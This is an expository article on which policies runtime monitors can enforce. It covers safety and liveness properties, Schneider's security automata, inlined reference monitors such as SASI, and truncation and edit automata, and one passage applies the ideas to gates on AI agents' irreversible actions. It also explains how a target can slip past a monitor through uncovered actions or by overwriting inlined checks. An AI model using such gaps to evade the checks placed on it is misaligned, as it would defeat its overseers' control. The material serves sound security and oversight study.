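# Which Policies a Runtime Monitor Can Enforce: From Security Automata to Edit Automata and Shields

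## Executions, policies, and the difference between safety and liveness

A runtime monitor watches a program as it runs and steps in before the program breaks a rule. A firewall does this for network traffic by inspecting each packet and dropping the ones its rules forbid. Similarly, a program must ask the operating-system kernel to open a file, and the kernel checks the program's permissions first. Computer scientists call the monitored program the *target*, whether it is a single process or an entire system.

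A monitor receives the target's steps one at a time, without knowing what comes next, and can respond in only a few ways. The theory of what such a mechanism can enforce dates from 2000, when Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that can only halt the target. Such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, roughly the rules whose every violation happens at an identifiable moment. In 2005 Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, that a monitor that can suppress the target's actions and insert others can also enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

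A *shield* is a monitor for a controller or learning agent that must respond to every input immediately. When the agent chooses an unsafe output, the shield replaces it with a safe one in the same step. A shield has no more information about the future than a firewall, so the same question arises about which rules it can guarantee.

### Executions and policies

An *action* is one step of the target that the monitor can observe, such as reading a file or sending a message. In some systems each memory access is an action, while in others only a procedure call is.

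An *execution* is a sequence of actions. A semicolon joins the actions, so open; read; close is an execution of length three. A raised dot, ·, stands for the empty execution, in which the target does nothing. Executions may also be infinite, because servers and operating systems have no planned end. Roşu (2012), in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, points out that nobody has seen an infinite execution, and treats infinity as a convenient abstraction.

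A finite execution σ′ is a *prefix* of an execution σ, written σ′ ≼ σ, if σ begins with σ′. The prefixes of open; read are ·, open, and open; read itself. At any moment in a run, the monitor can base its decisions only on the prefix so far.

A *policy* is a condition on the whole set of executions that a target can produce. Schneider deliberately chose this broad definition, because a theorem about which policies monitors can enforce would be trivial if the definition already excluded the policies they can't enforce.

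Some policies come down to a test on each execution separately, and these are the *properties*. In symbols, a policy Q is a property if there is a test P on single executions such that, for every set of executions Σ,

Q(Σ) ⇔ ∀σ ∈ Σ : P(σ)

An execution is *valid* if it satisfies P and *invalid* otherwise. Because P determines the property, P usually denotes the property too.

"The target never opens a private file" is a property because we can check it by looking for the forbidden action in each execution separately. Ligatti and colleagues give an example of a policy that is not a property, which requires the cryptographic keys used across all executions to be uniformly distributed over the possible keys. Suppose a system has two possible keys and a target has two executions, one using each key. This target satisfies the policy. If a test on single executions could express the policy, both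 executions would pass it, so a target with only the first execution would also satisfy the policy. But that target always uses the same key, so its keys are not uniformly distributed. Policies on information flow, which restrict what an observer can infer about secrets, are not properties either, for a similar reason.

A monitor observes one execution at a time, so it can exactly enforce only policies that are properties. It cannot enforce every property, and dividing properties into safety and liveness is the first step in determining which ones it can.

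### The two definitions

Leslie Lamport drew the distinction informally in 1977. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property requires that some good thing eventually does. Lamport later defined safety formally, and shortly afterwards Alpern and Schneider did the same for liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They considered only infinite sequences of program states, and represented a program that stops by repeating its final state forever. Ligatti and colleagues restated both definitions for finite and infinite sequences of actions, which suits monitors better.

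A property P is a *safety property* if every invalid execution has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair:

∀σ : ¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃ finite σ′ ≼ σ : ∀τ with σ′ ≼ τ : ¬P(τ)

By the end of the prefix σ′, the bad thing has happened. Since σ′ counts as a continuation of itself, it is also invalid.

It follows that every prefix of a valid execution is valid. An invalid prefix would itself contain a prefix that no continuation can make valid, so the longer execution would be invalid too. It also follows that an infinite execution is valid whenever all its finite prefixes are, because an invalid infinite execution would have an invalid finite prefix. Pasqua and Mastroeni combine these facts in *On topologies for (hyper)properties*, where a property is a safety property if and only if its valid executions are exactly those whose finite prefixes are all valid.

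The condition "every prefix of a valid execution is valid" is enough to define safety when all executions are finite, but it is too weak when executions can be infinite. Roşu showed this with a counting argument: strictly more properties meet the condition than there are safety properties. For example, the property "the target terminates" holds for every finite execution and no infinite one. It meets the condition because every prefix of a valid execution is finite and therefore valid. But it is not a safety property, because an infinite execution violates it even though none of that execution's finite prefixes do.

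A property P is a *liveness property* if every finite execution has some valid continuation:

∀ finite σ : ∃τ with σ ≼ τ : P(τ)

Whatever the target has done so far, it can still satisfy a liveness policy by later doing the good thing the policy requires. That good thing can be an infinite collection of separate steps, as in Alpern and Schneider's example of a process that must make progress infinitely often.

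Alpern and Schneider also argued that no looser definition of liveness would work. If some finite execution has no valid continuation, then that execution is itself a bad thing that the property rules out, so the property is at least partly about safety. They also considered a few stricter definitions. One would require a single continuation that repairs every finite execution. This excludes the rule "if A holds at the start, then from some point on B always holds; otherwise from some point on B never holds", because the right continuation depends on how the execution began. Alpern and Schneider thought this rule was plainly a matter of liveness. They did not claim to have proved their definition correct, because "good thing" and "bad thing" are informal ideas and it seemed naive to them to hope for such a proof.

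The only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the trivial one that every execution satisfies. Any other safety property has an invalid execution, and therefore a finite prefix that no continuation can make valid, but liveness requires every finite prefix to have a valid continuation.

### Four rules put to the test

The policy "never open a private file" is a safety property. Any invalid execution contains the forbidden action, and the prefix ending there is invalid and can't be made valid by anything the target does later. For the same reason, the policy is not a liveness property.

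Under the policy "eventually log out", an execution is valid if it contains a logout. Appending a logout makes any finite execution valid, so this is a liveness property. It is not a safety property, because a session without a logout is invalid, yet every finite prefix of it can still be extended to a valid execution.

The policy *never terminate* is a liveness property, not a safety property, despite the word "never". Its valid executions are the infinite ones, so every finite execution is invalid but can become valid by continuing forever. The opposite policy, "the target terminates", is also a liveness property, because every finite execution already satisfies it.

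The policy *release a resource within ten steps* requires a release among the ten actions after each acquire. If the target acquires the resource, takes three other actions and then stops, has it broken the rule?

A rule that every acquire must be followed by a release within ten actions can be read as allowing executions that end before the ten actions are up. On this reading, an execution is invalid only if ten actions follow some acquire with no release among them. No later action can undo that violation, so the rule is a safety property. Roşu describes finite executions as unfinished computations, and accordingly classifies as safety the rule that every process that starts must stop before ten time units have passed. Schneider also classifies as safety the rule that no user may wait for a resource longer than some fixed maximum.

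The other answer is yes, because the target stopped without releasing the resource. This reading treats a finite execution as the target's whole run. The execution acquire is then invalid, while acquire; release is valid. A valid execution has an invalid prefix, so the rule is not a safety property. It is not a liveness property either, because an acquire followed by ten unrelated actions still cannot be extended into a valid execution. Ligatti and colleagues use this stricter reading in a related example, where the target must eventually close every resource it opens and an execution that stops with a resource open is invalid. The stricter reading is reasonable because the target may produce no further actions.

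Both readings are legitimate. The definitions of safety and liveness are the same in both, but the set of valid executions differs. If a monitor halts the target while the target holds the resource, it complies with the policy under the first reading but causes a violation under the second. The policy's author therefore has to decide after which finite executions the target may stop.

### Splitting a property into a safety part and a liveness part

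Many useful rules, like the strict version of the ten-step rule, are neither safety nor liveness properties. But Alpern and Schneider proved that for every property P, there are a safety property S and a liveness property L such that an execution satisfies P exactly when it satisfies both S and L. For example, total correctness requires that a program never finish with a wrong answer (safety) and that it finish (liveness).

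Their construction works for any property, and it carries over to finite and infinite executions together, as Pasqua and Mastroeni showed. For S, take the smallest safety property that contains P. An execution belongs to S if each of its finite prefixes has at least one continuation in P, in other words if at no point has it become hopeless. For L, take everything in P together with everything outside S:

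L = P ∪ (all executions not in S)

Every execution in L is either in P or outside S, so an execution in both S and L must be in P. Conversely, every execution in P is in both S and L. L is also a liveness property, because every finite execution σ has a continuation in L. If σ has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, σ is hopeless, so it lies outside S and is therefore in L, and σ counts as its own continuation.

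Some properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, let P be the property that only the empty execution · and the execution a; a satisfy. If a flips a switch, P requires the target to either leave the switch alone or flip it twice and then stop. P is not a safety property, because the execution a is invalid but can be extended to the valid execution a; a. It is not a liveness property either, because no extension of a; a; a is valid.

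The safety part, S, contains every execution that is in P or can be extended to one in P. These are ·, a, and a; a, so S is the rule "do nothing except a, and do it at most twice". The liveness part, L, contains P and everything outside S. That is every execution except a, so L is the rule "do not stop after exactly one a". L meets the definition of liveness because its one invalid execution, a, becomes valid as soon as another action follows, though the rule hardly sounds like a promise that something good will happen. The executions in both S and L are · and a; a, which are the two in P.

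The safety part of such a split carries more information than the liveness part. Alpern and Schneider proved that, on any system with more than one state, every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties. The argument is short when executions can be finite or infinite. Adding all finite executions to P gives a liveness property, since every finite execution then satisfies it. Adding all infinite executions to P instead also gives a liveness property, since every finite execution can be continued forever. No execution is both finite and infinite, so the intersection of the two enlarged properties is P. Gordon Plotkin, whose topological description of safety and liveness Alpern and Schneider used in their proof, was unhappy with their definition for a similar reason, namely that the intersection of two liveness properties need not be a liveness property. The set S, by contrast,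 is the smallest safety property that contains P, and the executions outside it are exactly those that, after finitely many actions, have violated P in a way that no later actions can fix.

For the strict version of the ten-step rule, S is the lenient version. The liveness part excludes only the executions in which the target stops while still holding the resource, before the ten steps run out.

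## Monitors that can only halt the target

Schneider's theory covers mechanisms that check each step the target is about to take and terminate the target if that step would break the policy. It excludes compilers and theorem provers, because they analyze the program's text and can derive information about executions that have not happened. Schneider also left out tools that rewrite a program before it runs, since judging them requires a definition of when the rewritten program is equivalent to the original.

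### Why the policy must be a safety property

Because a monitor observes only one execution, the policy must be a property. The monitor also cannot foresee what the target will do next, and the target may stop at any time. Suppose that a finite execution τ is invalid but that some longer execution beginning with τ is valid. If the monitor lets the target complete τ in the hope that the rest will follow, the target may stop right there and leave a violation behind. The monitor must therefore prevent τ, and in doing so it prevents every continuation of τ as well. If the monitor is to enforce exactly this policy, none of those continuations can be valid:

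¬P(τ) ⇒ ∀σ : ¬P(τ; σ), for every finite τ

This condition is called *prefix closure* because it means that every prefix of a valid execution is also valid. The policy "eventually log out" does not satisfy it, because a session with a logout is valid but the empty execution is not. Halting the target before its first action would therefore violate the policy.

Finally, a monitor that halts the target does so at some particular step, after finitely many actions. Every invalid execution must therefore have an invalid finite prefix:

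¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃ finite σ′ ≼ σ : ¬P(σ′)

This rules out the policy "the target terminates", which satisfies prefix closure but has no invalid finite executions.

Together, these conditions define a safety property. Every invalid execution has an invalid finite prefix, and by prefix closure no continuation of that prefix is valid.

A halting monitor can exactly enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. Schneider promises a "precise characterization" of the enforceable policies in his abstract, but acknowledges in the paper that some safety properties have no monitor. For instance, a monitor cannot stop a clock, so it cannot enforce a deadline in seconds. A monitor must also be able to compute the test P, a requirement Schneider left implicit.

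Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, later described Schneider's class as only an upper bound, and pointed out that the monitor's response must itself comply with the policy. In their model, every execution is infinite and termination is an action like any other. The policy "never terminate" is therefore a safety property, because it forbids a particular action. It would be a liveness property in a model where terminated executions are finite. A monitor that can respond only by terminating the target cannot enforce this policy.

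### Security automata

Schneider specified safety properties with a kind of state machine that a monitor can run alongside the target. A *security automaton* consists of

- a countable set Q of states;
- a set Q₀ ⊆ Q of initial states;
- a countable set I of input symbols, which here are the target's actions;
- a transition function δ, which gives, for each state q and action a, the set δ(q, a) of states that the automaton can move to.

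The automaton may be in several states at once. Let Q′ be the set of its current states, initially Q₀. When the automaton reads an action a, the new Q′ is the union of the sets δ(q, a) for all q in the old Q′. The automaton rejects the execution if Q′ ever becomes empty and accepts it otherwise. Acceptance doesn't depend on reaching a final state, so the definition also works for infinite executions.

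Once Q′ is empty, it stays empty whatever actions follow. Every rejected execution therefore has a finite prefix with no accepted continuation, so the accepted executions form a safety property.

Conversely, every safety property over a countable set of actions has a security automaton. Its states are the valid finite executions, and its initial state is the empty execution ·. Action a leads from state σ to state σ; a if σ; a is valid, and otherwise there is no transition. This automaton accepts an execution exactly when all its finite prefixes are valid, which for a safety property means exactly when the execution itself is valid. (If · is invalid, there is no initial state and the automaton rejects everything.) The construction usually produces infinitely many states, but most policies need far fewer.

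Schneider's main example has two states. A system that runs programs from the internet might try to prevent leaks with the policy "no Send after FileRead", under which a program may not send messages once it has read a file. The automaton starts in the state *no file read*. FileRead takes it to the state *file read*, and any other action leaves it where it is. Once it is in *file read*, every action except Send leaves it there, and Send has no transition.

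The automaton accepts the execution Send; FileRead; FileRead. It stays in *no file read* after the Send, moves to *file read* on the first FileRead, and remains there on the second. It rejects the execution FileRead; Compute; Send, where Compute is an action that neither reads a file nor sends a message. FileRead moves the automaton to *file read*, Compute leaves it there, and Send causes the rejection by emptying the set of current states.

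A monitor feeds the automaton each action just before the target performs it. If the automaton has a transition for that action from its current state, the monitor updates the state and lets the action happen; otherwise, it terminates the target. In the rejected execution above, the target reads the file and does its computation, but the monitor terminates it before it sends the message.

Drawing every state becomes impractical for larger policies, so Schneider also described automata using variables and rules for updating them. For access control, the main variable is a set A of triples ⟨p, o, r⟩, each meaning that user p has right r to object o. The automaton has a transition for an operation only if the matching triple is in A. Other transitions add triples to A or remove them, provided the user requesting the change has control of the object.

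### Payment without service

A second example shows what a halting monitor cannot provide. Suppose a customer C pays a seller for a service, written pay(C), and the seller then provides it, written serve(C). Schneider's automaton for a fair transaction allows only serve(C) after pay(C). The monitor halts a seller who takes the money and then tries to do anything else, such as serve a different customer.

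But the seller can take the money and do nothing. The execution that ends with pay(C) is valid under this policy because the automaton still has a current state when the seller stops. The monitor can also cause this outcome. If the seller attempts some other action after the payment, the monitor terminates the seller, and the customer never receives the service.

The customer would prefer a policy that guarantees service after payment. Under that policy, pay(C) is invalid on its own but pay(C); serve(C) is valid, so the policy violates prefix closure and no security automaton can express it. A policy that forbids payment before service is a safety property, but it would let the customer take the service and leave without paying.

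### Combining policies and tightening them

Two halting monitors that watch the same target enforce the conjunction of their policies, because the target can continue only while neither monitor halts it. A single automaton can enforce the same conjunction. Its states are pairs, with one state from each of the original automata, and it rejects an execution exactly when at least one of them does.

When a monitor halts the target, it cannot violate another monitor's safety policy, because halting leaves a prefix of the execution, and every prefix of a valid execution is valid. A monitor that inserts actions lacks this guarantee, since another policy might forbid the inserted action.

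Schneider recommended writing a large policy as a collection of small ones. The small policies are easier to understand, and different parts of a system can enforce them. In a distributed system, for example, each machine can run the automaton for its own actions, which reduces communication and makes each policy depend on only one machine.

A monitor that enforces a policy P′ also prevents violations of any weaker policy P, meaning one that every execution satisfying P′ also satisfies. Halting monitors can therefore be useful even for policies that are not safety properties. For example, a monitor that halts every target after a million steps guarantees termination, but it also cuts off a target that would have finished by itself one step later.

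The policy "No Send after FileRead" is meant to control information flow, which no halting monitor can enforce exactly. Schneider noted that monitors advertised as preventing information flow actually enforce some stricter policy. In this case, the monitor also blocks harmless programs, such as one that reads a public file and then sends an unrelated greeting. At the extreme, a useless monitor that never lets the target act would still comply with every policy that a halting monitor can enforce.

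### What the monitor needs

An automaton can have infinitely many states, but a computer has finite memory. Schneider's example is the rule that a variable must at each step equal the sum of all its earlier values, which requires the monitor to store a sum that can grow without limit. Schneider did not expect this to matter much, because the policies that real systems enforce need only modest storage.

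The monitor must also be able to stop the target from taking further actions. The target must not be able to change the automaton's state or take actions that the automaton doesn't receive. The usual protection is to put the monitor in separate memory, as an operating system does when it checks a program's request to open a file.

Schneider, Morrisett and Harper explain in *A Language-Based Approach to Security* that this separation adds overhead, because the processor has to switch from the target to the monitor and back at every relevant action, and the system has to copy data between them. The policy can also refer only to actions that trigger such a switch. Requests to the kernel do, but an email program can open an attached script without making any request that the kernel would recognise as opening a script.

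Hardware can sometimes reduce the overhead of monitoring. Most memory accesses do not change the state of a memory-protection automaton, so the monitor does not need to process them. The processor can let these through and interrupt the target only for the rest. The hardware settings that determine which accesses trigger an interrupt then need protection too, since a target that could change them could hide its violations.

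### Building the monitor into the program

The alternative is an *inlined reference monitor*, monitoring code that a tool inserts into the target before the target runs. *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 1999) describes two prototypes, one for Intel x86 assembly code and one for Java bytecode, the instructions a compiler produces from a Java program.

In principle, SASI puts a copy of the whole automaton in front of every instruction. It then simplifies each copy, since the instruction that follows is already known. For example, a policy might require a routine to push exactly one value onto the stack before returning, and the routine might have three instructions: multiply, push, return. Multiplying is neither a push nor a return, so SASI removes the copy in front of it. The copy in front of the push is reduced to a check that no push has happened yet and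 an update recording this one. The copy in front of the return is reduced to a check that a push has happened.

Further analysis would show that the last check always succeeds if the three instructions run in order. Erlingsson and Schneider deliberately left out this kind of analysis to keep the rewriting tool small, because the policy holds only if the tool is correct. The components they wrote for the x86 version came to about 5,000 lines.

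To enforce "no Send after FileRead", the Java version of SASI adds a variable that starts at 0. Before each instruction that reads a file, it inserts code that sets the variable to 1. Before each instruction that sends a message, it inserts code that halts the program if the variable is 1.

Because this code is inside the target, the target must be kept from overwriting the variable or jumping past the check. Java's type system mostly prevents this, because a program cannot access a variable whose name and type are unavailable to it, or jump to an instruction without a label. The policy must also forbid a few indirect ways to do either, such as loading new classes while the program runs.

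x86 code has no such type system, so SASI adds a memory-protection policy to whatever policy the user wants. It restricts where the program can write and where it can jump. Erlingsson and Schneider sketched a proof that this is enough. Suppose that some instruction is the first to subvert the monitor. It must be a write, a branch, a call or a return, and SASI has placed a check directly before each of these. Nothing has subverted the monitor earlier, so the check must have run, and it would have halted the program. The proof relies on the code coming from the gcc compiler, which follows certain conventions and does not produce programs that modify themselves.

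Erlingsson and Schneider timed three x86 programs with only the memory-protection policy in place, which protects the monitor, and no policies of the user's own. The programs took 1.36, 1.65 and 3.64 times as long as the unmodified versions, and the one that used memory most heavily slowed down the most. MiSFIT, a specialised tool that enforces only memory protection, took 1.33, 1.58 and 2.38 times as long.

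The results were better for Java, where Erlingsson and Schneider used SASI to reproduce the checks of the built-in Security Manager, which controlled access to files, networks and other resources. The specification took about four pages, and they found no statistically significant difference in overhead between the SASI checks and the originals.

Even so, they did not think either prototype could become a practical tool. For example, the policy language could not store a text string in the automaton's state, which made it awkward to require that a program use the same string in several operations. Their next tool, PoET/PSLang, handled only Java bytecode and had a policy language that was easier to use.

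If a software developer inlines the monitor, the user has to trust that the developer did it properly. *A Proof Carrying Code Framework for Inlined Reference Monitors in Java Bytecode* (2010) addresses this problem for mobile applications. The developer supplies a proof along with the rewritten program that it complies with the policy, and the user's device only has to check the proof.

### Covering every way of performing an action

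How well the automaton for "no Send after FileRead" works depends on its definitions of Send and FileRead. If the definition of Send omits some way of sending a message, the target can read a file and send the contents that way, and the automaton will still accept the run. Schneider warned that some ways of sending may be hidden inside the target and that the policy's author has to find them all.

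Erlingsson and Schneider's example policy defines Send as a call to one particular Java method, which writes a single byte to a network connection. Java has other methods that write a whole array of bytes at once, and a program that used one of them would not trigger the check. A call can also name a more general output stream class and reach the network method only at run time. Vanoverberghe and Piessens, in *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language*, call it "non-trivial" to guarantee that an inlined monitor intercepts every relevant event in such code.

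A monitor that checks every machine instruction can still have trouble recognising function calls. SASI's x86 version could observe every instruction, but x86 code does not mark where a function call begins. The policy writer had to recognise calls from typical instruction sequences, which Erlingsson and Schneider found awkward and error-prone.

Java's developers eventually gave up on their own Security Manager because covering everything took too much work. In *JEP 486*, the proposal that permanently disabled it from version 24 of Java's development kit, Mullan and Buckley report that over 1,000 methods had to check for permission. Java's developers had to review every change to those methods with security in mind. Hardly any applications turned the Security Manager on, and most of those that did granted their code every permission. Mullan and Buckley add that truly malicious code has countless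 ways around its interception of calls, and they recommend restricting Java programs from outside instead, with containers or operating system mechanisms. A monitor at that boundary has far fewer kinds of action to cover, but it can no longer enforce policies about what happens inside the program.

### Is termination too drastic?

Schneider anticipated the objection that terminating a program over one forbidden step is too harsh. The monitor could instead notify the target that the step is not allowed and let it try another. Mullan and Buckley give a modern example, a small tool that rewrites bytecode as Java loads it. The tool makes each call that would shut down the Java runtime throw an exception instead, which the program can catch and continue.

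Schneider replied that halting is the more general response. When the monitor refuses an action, the execution up to that point is valid, so stopping there always complies with a safety property. Continuing requires another valid action, and there may be none. Schneider's example is a limit on how many steps a user can wait for a resource. If the limit is reached and the target cannot yet provide the resource, any further step breaks the rule. Halting complies because the target then takes no more steps.

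Letting monitors choose between notifying and halting would therefore make no more policies enforceable, and requiring them to notify would make some unenforceable. Schneider conceded that whether the lost policies matter in practice was an open question. The argument also concerns only which policies a monitor can enforce. A web server that refuses a forbidden request and keeps running is far more useful than one that shuts down, even if both comply with the same policy.

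Schneider also thought it did not matter whether a monitor terminates the target or substitutes an acceptable step for the forbidden one. That is plausible if every action takes effect as soon as the monitor lets it pass, as the argument for prefix closure assumes. But a monitor might be able to hold back the customer's payment until the seller provides the service, and release both together. If the seller stopped before providing it, the payment would never go through.

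## What counts as enforcing a policy

Schneider's automaton accepts or rejects the sequence of actions that the target attempts. It cannot describe a monitor that changes this sequence, such as one that holds back a payment until the seller provides the service. In 2002 Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, proposed treating a monitor as a transformer that takes the execution the target attempts as input and outputs the execution that takes place. Only the output has to comply with the policy, because outsiders cannot observe the input.

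### Monitors as transformers

Let M(σ) be the output of a monitor M when the target attempts the execution σ. The monitor is a deterministic state machine. At each step, its current state and the target's next action determine its new state and what it outputs, if anything.

When σ is infinite, M never finishes reading it, so M(σ) must be defined separately. In their 2005 paper, Ligatti and colleagues let the monitor output at most one action per step, and defined M(σ) as the execution whose finite prefixes are exactly the sequences that M has output by some point. An infinite input can have a finite output, for example when the monitor halts the target.

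A *truncation automaton* is a monitor that can only let an action pass or halt the target. Its transition function δ gives, for each state q and action a, either a new state or the symbol *halt*:

- if δ(q, a) = q′, the automaton outputs a and moves to q′;
- if δ(q, a) = halt, it outputs nothing and discards the rest of the input.

A truncation automaton is essentially Schneider's automaton with a single current state, and with *halt* in place of a missing transition. Under the policy "no Send after FileRead", Schneider's automaton rejects the input FileRead; Compute; Send; Compute, while the truncation automaton turns it into FileRead; Compute. A monitor that could drop single actions might output FileRead; Compute; Compute, which also complies. The truncation automaton and this monitor both disallow the same Send, so a theory can distinguish them only if it describes outputs.

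### Soundness and transparency

A transformer could in principle turn any execution into any other, so the theory needs a standard for what it should do. Ligatti and colleagues adopted two requirements. *Soundness* means that every output satisfies the policy:

∀σ : P(M(σ))

*Transparency* means that the monitor leaves valid executions as they are, or changes them only into equivalent ones:

∀σ : P(σ) ⇒ M(σ) ≅ σ

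The symbol ≅ stands for whatever notion of equivalence suits the system. The strictest choice is equality.

Neither soundness nor transparency is enough by itself. A monitor that outputs nothing is sound for every policy that allows the empty execution. A monitor that passes everything on unchanged is transparent for every policy, but it is sound only for the trivial policy that every execution satisfies.

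A monitor only reacts to the target's actions, so if the target does nothing, the output is also empty. No monitor can therefore be sound for a policy that forbids the empty execution, such as "eventually log out". In their early papers, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker assumed that every property allows the empty execution, reasoning that a program that hasn't started hasn't violated anything. They dropped the assumption in 2005, but it reappears below as a condition in a theorem.

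### Conservative, precise and effective enforcement

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, gave three definitions of enforcement, for finite executions:

- M *conservatively* enforces P if it is sound.
- M *precisely* enforces P if it is sound and, whenever σ is valid, M(σ′) = σ′ for every prefix σ′ of σ.
- M *effectively* enforces P if it is sound and, whenever σ is valid, M(σ) ≅ σ.

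Conservative enforcement places no limit on how much the monitor interferes with harmless programs. For example, a monitor that halts every program after a million steps conservatively enforces termination.

A monitor has no access to future actions, so M(σ′) is what it has output by the time it has read σ′. Precise enforcement therefore requires the monitor to output each action of a valid execution before it reads the next one. Effective enforcement compares only the complete input with the complete output, so the monitor may hold actions back and release them later.

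To compare the definitions, consider a single sale whose only valid executions are · and pay; serve. Suppose the target attempts pay; serve under each of three monitors.

| Monitor | Output after pay | Output after pay; serve | Kind of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts at once | · | · | Conservative |
| Holds pay until serve arrives | · | pay; serve | Conservative and effective |
| Passes every action on | pay | pay; serve | None |

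The table takes ≅ to be equality and assumes that the second monitor outputs nothing on any other input. The monitor that passes everything on outputs each action as the target produces it, as precise enforcement requires. But it is unsound, because the target might stop after pay, and pay alone is invalid.

No monitor can precisely enforce this policy. After reading `pay`, it would have to output `pay` because `serve` might follow, but also withhold it because the sequence might end there.

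Suppose M precisely enforces P, and let σ′ be a prefix of a valid execution. Then M(σ′) = σ′ by the timing requirement, and M(σ′) is valid by soundness, so σ′ is valid. Every prefix of a valid execution is therefore valid, which for finite executions means that P is a safety property.

This proof doesn't depend on what the monitor can do. Accordingly, Ligatti and colleagues found that a monitor that can suppress and insert actions precisely enforces the same properties as one that can only halt the target, provided the target may attempt any sequence of actions. These extra abilities help only under a definition of enforcement that permits delay or treats different executions as equivalent.

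Whether delay is acceptable depends on the target. Ligatti and colleagues thought precise enforcement was often the right standard for interactive programs, which need an action to return a value before they can continue. Suppose the monitor withholds pay until the seller's program attempts serve, but the program waits for confirmation of the payment before it provides the service. The sale never happens. This still counts as effective enforcement, because the target attempted only pay, which is invalid, and the monitor output the empty execution, which is valid. The definition takes the input as given, although in practice a program's next action can depend on what the monitor has output so far.

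This problem is pressing for AI agents that send emails or transfer money, since these actions can't be taken back. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies gates that decide on each action before it happens. Ray calls a gate transparent only if a compliant agent's actions all pass unaltered at every step, and effective if it is also sound. This is much closer to what was called precise enforcement in 2003 than to what was called effective enforcement, and it has the same consequence as precise enforcement. Ray's example is the policy that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. A monitor that can hold payments back can enforce this policy, but Ray's gates cannot.

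In 2005 Ligatti and colleagues set aside both conservative and precise enforcement because neither directly matches the two intuitive requirements. Conservative enforcement leaves out transparency, and precise enforcement adds a condition on timing. Setting both aside is reasonable for a general theory, but shields cannot do without the timing condition because they have to respond in the same step.

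### When two executions count as the same

Effective enforcement depends on the relation ≅. Ligatti and colleagues had three kinds of equivalence in mind:

- An action may be redundant, as when a program closes a file twice in a row.
- One action may do the work of several, such as a single command that opens a network connection and sends data on it.
- The order of independent actions may not matter, as when a program opens two different files.

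The relation ≅ must be reflexive, symmetric and transitive. If σ ≅ τ, the policy must also treat both executions as valid or both as invalid. The 2005 version states this second requirement for all properties. Taken literally, that would leave equality as the only possible relation, because the property "the execution is exactly σ" distinguishes σ from every other execution. The requirement makes sense if it covers only the policies that someone actually wants to enforce on the system, as in the 2003 version.

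This still leaves a great deal of freedom, enough to make the definition nearly empty:

*For every property P that allows the empty execution, there is an equivalence relation under which a monitor that halts the target at once effectively enforces P.*

For the proof, let σ ≅ τ whenever σ and τ are both valid or both invalid. This is an equivalence relation, and P has the same value on equivalent executions. The monitor always outputs ·, which is valid, so the monitor is sound. Any valid input is equivalent to ·, so the monitor is also transparent. The monitor never evaluates P, so the theorem covers even undecidable properties.

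Even a relation that looks sensible can have the same effect. Suppose a lamp has two actions, on and off, and the policy is that the target must switch the lamp on and off in turn, any finite number of times, and leave it off. The valid executions are ·, on; off, on; off; on; off, and longer repetitions of the same pair. This is not a safety property, because the invalid execution on can be extended to the valid execution on; off.

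Now suppose that on; off is equivalent to doing nothing, since the lamp ends up as it was. Every valid execution is then equivalent to the empty one. A monitor that halts the target before its first action is therefore sound and transparent, so it effectively enforces a property that is not a safety property. The monitor qualifies even though it never lets the lamp come on, because the relation compares only the lamp's final state and ignores the light that people switch it on for.

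Ligatti and colleagues described a similar case in 2003, with a login window that the target can open and close. The policy requires the target to close the window first, then allows it to open and close the window any number of times. They treated all these executions as equivalent to closing the window once. A truncation automaton can then enforce the policy by allowing the first close and halting the target, even though the policy is not a safety property. They noted that the non-safety properties a truncation automaton can enforce this way are very limited.

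In 2005 the same three researchers did most of their analysis with equality in place of ≅ because, they said, the equivalence relation complicated the theorems and proofs with little benefit. They also pointed out that a monitor that enforces a property up to equality also enforces it up to any equivalence that the policy respects, since equal executions are equivalent under any such relation. A stronger reason comes from the theorem about halting at once. If the relation can be chosen freely, whether a monitor can enforce a policy may depend more on the relation than on the monitor. Equality removes that choice, and the monitor that keeps the lamp off fails because it changes the sequence on; off to ·.

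Requiring equality excludes some harmless monitors, such as one that removes the second of two consecutive closes. It also ignores delay, because it compares only the sequences. When the monitor holds the payment until the seller provides the service, its output is pay; serve, which equals its input however long the payment was held.

### What a truncation automaton can enforce

With equality as the standard, the powers of a truncation automaton have an exact description. A truncation automaton effectively enforces P up to equality if and only if

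1. P is a safety property;
2. P allows the empty execution; and
3. an algorithm can decide, for every finite execution σ, whether P(σ) holds.

Ligatti and colleagues proved this for finite and infinite executions together, extending earlier results about targets that always terminate.

We first assume that P meets the three conditions. A monitor can then run the security automaton described earlier, whose states are the valid finite executions, and halt the target wherever the automaton has no transition. The second condition gives the automaton an initial state, and the third makes its transitions computable.

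If the input is valid, the automaton lets every action pass, so the output equals the input. An invalid input has an invalid finite prefix, and the automaton halts the target just before the target completes the shortest such prefix. The output up to that point is valid.

Now suppose that some truncation automaton T effectively enforces P up to equality. All three conditions follow from how T behaves.

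*The empty execution is valid.* If the target does nothing, T outputs ·, and every output of T is valid.

*P is decidable on finite executions.* We can check whether a finite execution σ is valid by running T on it and comparing the output with σ. T outputs σ unchanged if σ is valid and must output something else if it is invalid. The run ends because σ is finite and each step of T is computable.

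*P is a safety property.* Let σ be any invalid execution, finite or infinite. T cannot output all of σ, so it halts the target at some action. Let σ′ be the prefix of σ that ends with this action. On any execution τ that extends σ′, T reads the same actions up to that point and halts there too, so its output is not τ. But T outputs every valid execution unchanged, so τ is invalid. Every extension of σ′ is therefore invalid, as safety requires.

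Schneider showed that a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties, but did not determine which ones. The theorem settles this for monitors that can refuse any action. Its condition on the empty execution excludes only the safety property that no execution satisfies. Every execution is a continuation of ·, so if · is invalid, the definition of safety makes every execution invalid. All other exceptions are properties that no algorithm can decide. A deadline in seconds may meet all three conditions, but it is not a counterexample, because a monitor cannot refuse a tick of the clock.

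A truncation automaton never delays an action, so if it outputs a valid execution unchanged, it has also output each action at the step when the target attempted it. For these automata, effective enforcement up to equality and precise enforcement are therefore equivalent.

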